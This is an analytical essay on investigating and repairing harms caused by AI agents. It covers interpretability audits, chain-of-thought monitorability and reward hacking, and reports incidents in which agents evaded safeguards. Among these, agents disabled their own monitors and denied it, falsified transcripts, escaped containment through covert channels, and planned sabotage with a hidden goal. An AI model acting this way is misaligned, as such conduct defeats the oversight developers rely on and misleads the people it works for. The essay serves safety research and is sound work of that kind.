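In the game that Marks and colleagues designed, auditors could trace the behaviour to its source. Anthropic's automated auditor could search the training data by meaning, and the researchers found that this search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. An auditor could find a clue in the model's activations, look for related passages in the data, and then question the model about them.

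Models also sometimes reveal what they were trained on. In AuditBench, when the auditor made the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of a conversation, it began inventing users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in up to 15 of 16 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and others, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training. It guessed the subject of that training better than agents that could only question the model.

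These methods recover the subject of the training, but they do not identify which examples caused a particular action. The planted behaviours also came from small, concentrated datasets, at most 40,000 documents on one subject in AuditBench, while developers train commercial models on trillions of words. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops more diffusely.

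To make training examples, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and to plan the sabotage in private notes. They deleted the instructions and notes, then trained one of the saboteur models on what was left. When they later gave this model the words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued by announcing a plan to sabotage Anthropic with back doors. They suggest that the model may have picked up the goal from traces in the remaining text that a reader wouldn't notice. An investigator who searched the training data for a statement of that goal might have found nothing and wrongly cleared the data.

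Researchers get firmer answers when they control the training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. When they removed the representations that this training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. The experiment connects specific training to a change inside the network and then to a change in behaviour. Outsiders can't run such an experiment after an incident unless they have the model and can repeat its training. In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI could look for the cause in its records of past training runs.

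### Written reasoning as evidence

Chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and investigators of the July attack relied on it to work out what the agents wanted. It also revealed a hidden motive in the sabotage audit. A supposed employee cited an emergency rule and demanded that one of the saboteurs release a model without permission. The saboteur looked up the rule, found that it didn't exist and refused, as a well-behaved model should. But in its reasoning it had written that its hidden goal was sabotage, and that refusing might earn it the trust and freedom to do more damage later.

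Chain of thought is called faithful when it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something that ought to affect the answer, such as adding a note to an exam question that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and gives reasons that never mention the professor, its reasoning has left out a cause. The test catches omissions that the researchers thought of in advance, and passing it with one note is weak evidence that the model would pass with others.

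*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a broader version of this idea to explanations and interpretability tools, measuring how much they help one model predict what another will do. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't improve the predictions gets no credit. A disassembly meets the same standard if it lets a reader predict when the toy worm will beep.

Researchers, several of them from OpenAI, called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents in a 2025 paper, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less able to monitor the model's reasoning than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, a more detailed document that OpenAI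 published with the model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and rates Astra as significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to mean the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

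OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a fair point about how likely Astra is to cause harm, but it is less reassuring for an investigator, because if an agent can leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, a clean transcript is weaker evidence of innocence even if the agent usually behaves well. Incriminating reasoning is still good evidence, as it was with the saboteur.

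Fortune (2026) reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next token, so it can do more computation without producing more text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until no person could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

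OpenAI concluded from its results that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The main candidates are the interpretability methods described above.

### What sceptics object to

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) argues that tools which assign meanings to a finished network's parts fail when used to change its behaviour. The paper proposes building models whose intermediate steps have meanings from the start, and in which changing a step necessarily changes everything that depends on it.

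The evidence on changing behaviour is mixed. Swapping the representation of Texas for that of California had the effect researchers predicted, as did removing representations of ethical principles, but shifting activations towards honesty in AuditBench produced false confessions. One difference is that the researchers in the first two cases knew which concept they wanted to change, while an auditor in AuditBench did not know what was hidden. Models designed to be readable would avoid some of this trouble if they proved as capable as other models. They would not help anyone investigate an existing model, though, and a criminal would have no reason to choose a readable one.

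Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers sceptics by pointing to the field's history. He writes that for decades people assumed nobody could see inside these models, and that Olah was one of the first to try systematically. Amodei acknowledges that his view is coloured by what he saw at the companies where he worked. Research since 2022 has made real progress, but so far it has produced accounts of selected prompts and lists of relevant words, which fall short of the comparison Olah made with understanding a whole program.

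*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises an objection that more progress of the same kind won't remove. Auditors can check their findings against a known answer only when somebody has planted the behaviour, and there is no known answer for a commercial model. If a tool describes such a model as suspecting that it is in a test, nobody can look up whether it does. The paper borrows a distinction from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon between reports of information people had in mind during a task and explanations they worked out afterwards. A description of an activation could be either kind of account, and readers can't tell which from the text.

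Researchers can partly get round this by testing predictions. If a description implies that a model will sabotage code whenever it detects no monitoring, an auditor can set up that situation many times and count how often the sabotage occurs. The description then provides hypotheses, as did the strings that Ts'o and Zanarotti decoded on the first evening of their work. They could confirm their hypotheses by reading the routines that used the strings, but an auditor must rely on samples of behaviour, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

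## Does understanding one AI-driven harm protect against the next?

Microsoft's patch protected a server from every copy of Slammer. After investigators explain a harm that an AI model caused, four main measures could serve the same purpose: closing the flaw the model used, training the behaviour out of the model, adding a classifier (a program that sorts activity into harmless and suspicious), or withdrawing the model or some of its access.

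| Repair | What must stay the same for it to work | Does it reach copies of a model with public weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the flaw | The attacker needs that flaw | Yes, because the repair is on the victim's machine |
| Train the behaviour out | The model keeps its new weights and meets situations like those in training | No |
| Add a classifier | All activity passes through it, and the model can't switch it off | Only if whoever runs the copy installs it |
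| Withdraw the model or its access | The model runs only where its developer allows | No |

The last column matters because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Only the first repair would reliably protect against them.

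OpenAI is using all four repairs at once, so it is hard to tell from outside which of them works.

### One route closed, another found

When OpenAI's security team repaired the package service in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, it blocked a known route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and happened to wipe the agents' message board. By 8 July, agents had found a different way to the internet and started a new board by encoding messages in directory names. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they reopened the blocked route, which they didn't need.

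OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not recognize the significance of the messages seen in May. They repaired a security hole without knowing that the models had learned to look for such holes.

Rogero (2026) describes a similar pattern in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their agents tried other commands that would bypass the block. Rogero concludes that developers usually can't prevent every form of cheating.

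Some of the difficulty is a matter of numbers. Suppose that a test environment has some gap that any one run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding, and that a developer launches 20,000 runs. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If a repair makes each run ten times less likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in a round of testing falls to 18 percent, but over ten rounds it rises back to 86 percent. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. In July they weren't, because one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others.

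### Training the behaviour out

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that developers can train bad behaviour out of a model. In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, seeking power and cheating on tasks, in a small open model.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. After a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. For each test it calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

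closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that gave honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterwards would have closed 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the gap to 100 percent. The program combined the tests by multiplying the *n* results and taking the *n*th root. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6, but their combined score is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting a test.

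The researchers checked in three ways whether a repair worked in new situations:

- They scored the model on another test of the same failure, which the agents never saw or heard about.
- They ran conversations of up to five turns with Petri, the auditing program.
- They applied the same method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

On the unseen test, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the gains also appeared in the larger models. Under Petri, the repaired model did better for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the strictest check because the researchers had used the unseen test to choose which method to continue with.

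These repairs generalised when the agents worked from several tests, but not when they improved a model's score on a single test. Polygraph had a similar weakness with worms, since it needed at least three copies of an attack to separate its essential features from coincidental ones.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The 28 people each had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it, while an agent's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An earlier version of the study had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

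The new title is more accurate, because someone has to describe a failure well enough to score it before the agents can start. The agents did not have to find its cause. This kind of repair requires only being able to recognise a harm in several forms, which is much less understanding than the analysts of 1988 wanted.

That requirement is still hard to meet for behaviour like that of July, which took days to develop and involved hundreds of agents. Chen and colleagues expect that observing such failures at all will take many long runs. They also did not test whether a repair lasts when the developer keeps training the model for other tasks, as developers of commercial models do.

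They tried one repair on a model close to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent under Petri. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the Petri score, so this result isn't evidence about new situations. (In a separate study, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, also reduced known failures with an automated agent.)

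### When the repair stops at the edge of the training

Other experiments suggest that bad behaviour can spread to tasks where a repair doesn't work. Rogero describes research in which Anthropic let a model learn to cheat for rewards. The model also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training it on people's ratings of its answers removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested it only in chats would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

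In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger, which they call undetected systematic errors. They argue that much of the work of making models safe is hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be sure it had repaired the model when it had not. Partly to avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues chose failures that tests can measure, but they still caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of submitting the same model again in case it scored higher by chance.

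One repair that Rogero rates as more successful, inoculation prompting, is based on an idea about the cause. During training, the developer tells the model that it may exploit the scoring. A model that does so is then following instructions, so it doesn't learn to break them. The method has known gaps, and researchers don't understand well why it works.

Telling a model not to cheat does much less. In a 2025 METR experiment whose results Rogero reprints, a model cheated in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 80 percent when the instructions added "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent when they asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. Differences of this size may be due to chance, but no wording brought the rate below 70 percent.

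Developers can also change the scoring. Brad Knox, of the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI had marked the July test, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat cost nothing. Suppose that success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and getting caught costs *c*. If cheating succeeds with probability *p*, its expected reward is

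p − (1 − p)c

With no penalty, the expected gain from cheating is always positive. With a penalty of 1, it is positive only if cheating works more than half the time, and with a penalty of 9, only if cheating works more than 90 percent of the time.

The penalty helps only if the scorer can catch cheating. It may also backfire, because the agents in July already expected a check that would fail them for cheating, and they tried to find out how to fool it. A larger penalty would give such agents a stronger reason to attack the scorer.

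### Monitors that an agent can remove

OpenAI runs a classifier of this type for customers who use its models through its API. It reads a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the classifier can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. The classifier runs alongside the model without holding each action for approval, so an agent may finish something harmful before the classifier stops it.

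A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning staying readable, and OpenAI has reported that reading it became harder with GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also make monitoring harder by accident. Rogero cites experiments in which researchers used a monitor's verdicts in training, and the models learned to hide their intentions while still cheating. A developer who tries to train out whatever the monitor catches may therefore make the monitor ineffective.

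The monitor also has to stay switched on. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which an agent disabled monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took the instructions as permission to turn off alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

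In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found related weaknesses, including one that allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them all.

### Taking the model away

Withdrawing a model is the most complete repair as long as its developer holds the only copy. OpenAI locked up the research model behind most of the July attack that same month, so it can't take part in another. But this protects against only that model, and OpenAI went on developing others.

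At the end of September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra and, according to Financiarul, cited security problems. By then the company had spent two months studying what went wrong in July. This is some evidence that explaining one model's behaviour doesn't make the next one safe. It is weak evidence about whether any particular repair worked, because the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra may have had little to do with the July problems.

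OpenAI has also cut its models off from the live internet during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October, with the models practising on an "offline world" of stored web pages. This repair works whatever the agents' motives are, as long as the barrier holds. When OpenAI set agents to attack the barrier, the agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them and found a way to communicate through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added checks for attempts to collaborate.

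Developers can't protect customers this way, because many customers want agents that use the web. The October cases happened after the new rule took effect, but during ordinary coding jobs, which a restriction on training doesn't cover.

### Forty-four incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the risk that AI agents inside the leading companies act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report came with a list of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention.

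METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 incidents for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Of these, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of models that companies had shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
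| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked to stay anonymous | 2 |

The list isn't a fair way to rank companies. Anthropic accounts for almost half of it, largely because it publishes more detail about its models. METR also included only the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions from its own tests, and it can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 rated each incident's severity within its grade, although seven of the incidents involved that same model.

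The 44 incidents suggest that similar misbehaviour appears in different companies' models. If so, a repair that one developer makes by training leaves the same problem in other developers' models. The incidents are sometimes cited as proof that repairs don't last, but they can't show this, because METR didn't compare the models before and after a repair.

METR also reported that no agent had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That reassurance became doubtful in July, when agents put false entries in their own transcripts, and more so in October.

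### Known causes and unknown ones

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company's repairs in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said the known escapes were one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI has since dropped.

Disclosures can keep rising after the incidents have stopped, so a stream of announcements doesn't prove a stream of new incidents. OpenAI has been searching its logs back to January and has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its models. The Australian government heard about a breach of its health-care system 84 days after it happened.

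Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that an agent on an information-search task still reached a public chatbot on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI had announced tighter controls on its test environments. The agent did this through the service that looks up internet addresses. The research firm Transluce also said that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

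| Date in 2026 | What happened after earlier repairs | How well OpenAI understood the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | It knew the flaw, but those in charge didn't know the agents' habits |
| 20 September | An agent reached a public chatbot | It knew that agents tried to get out, but its repair left a gap |
| 3 October | An agent turned off security alerts | It had no satisfactory explanation |
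| 6 October | An agent removed its monitor and denied it | It had no satisfactory explanation |

The repair failed in the September case. OpenAI knew by then that agents looked for ways out and had tried to block them, but the network restrictions still had a hole. A thorough test of the network might have found it, but more analysis of the agents' motives wouldn't have.

The missing explanation matters more in the October cases. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. If the agent on 3 October misread an order to keep quiet, a clearer order would probably help, but it would change little if the agent was avoiding its monitors. The agent on 6 October is harder to excuse because it denied what it had done, but it may have dropped the monitor by accident and misreported its own work.

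In an earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions on the internet while trying to solve a task. OpenAI says that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and the institute thinks this lack of clear instructions may have contributed.

METR also suggests using ablation tests to investigate incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Nobody did this in the outside inquiry into the July incident. According to METR's statement, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), that inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

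### Can defenders manage without understanding the attacker?

Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for resilience with the history of cybersecurity, in which defenders could install a patch without knowing who would attack or why. An essay published by Tech Policy Press applies that history to AI agents, arguing that no company can secure them alone and that the internet's tradition of collaborative security should extend to them.

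The evidence from victims mostly supports this. Hugging Face made its repairs before anybody knew which model was responsible, and the patches for Slammer and WannaCry came out before the worms did. When OpenAI's agents attacked its new barrier, they found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many programs include. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw. Anyone who installs that version is protected from the flaw, whoever tries to use it.

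The Brotli case also raises a concern about resilience, because users went more than half a year without a finished fix. An attacker with similar agents could have found the flaw in that time.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July attack, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still have the same motives, will search just as hard for the remaining holes. She wants developers to change what the agents are trying to do, under rules that apply to every company.

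Her argument fits what happened inside OpenAI. In July agents found a new way out within three days of the first repairs, and in September one got past controls that were about a month old. A developer that runs thousands of its most capable agents against the same barrier is especially vulnerable, because the barrier has to hold in every run.

Defenders can sometimes find flaws before an attacker does. OpenAI's testers used agents of the same kind to find the flaws in the virtual machines before training runs restarted. Defenders can search first if they own the system and are willing to stop work while they look. OpenAI stopped twice in three months. A hospital or a government department can't close every time somebody releases a better model, and few have agents as good as OpenAI's.

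Changing the agents' motives wouldn't protect the hospital from a criminal who runs a downloaded model, since the criminal would choose what the model is for. Thirty minutes of training improved the small models in Chen and colleagues' study, and undoing a repair may well take as little. The hospital would have to rely on patches and limited access against such an attacker.

The October cases fit neither argument neatly, because there was no flaw to patch. A coding agent needs permission to change code, and the monitor was code that it could change. OpenAI could move its monitors where agents can't edit them, which would help whether the agents were careless or evasive. It would still need to know which they were to decide what else to let them edit.
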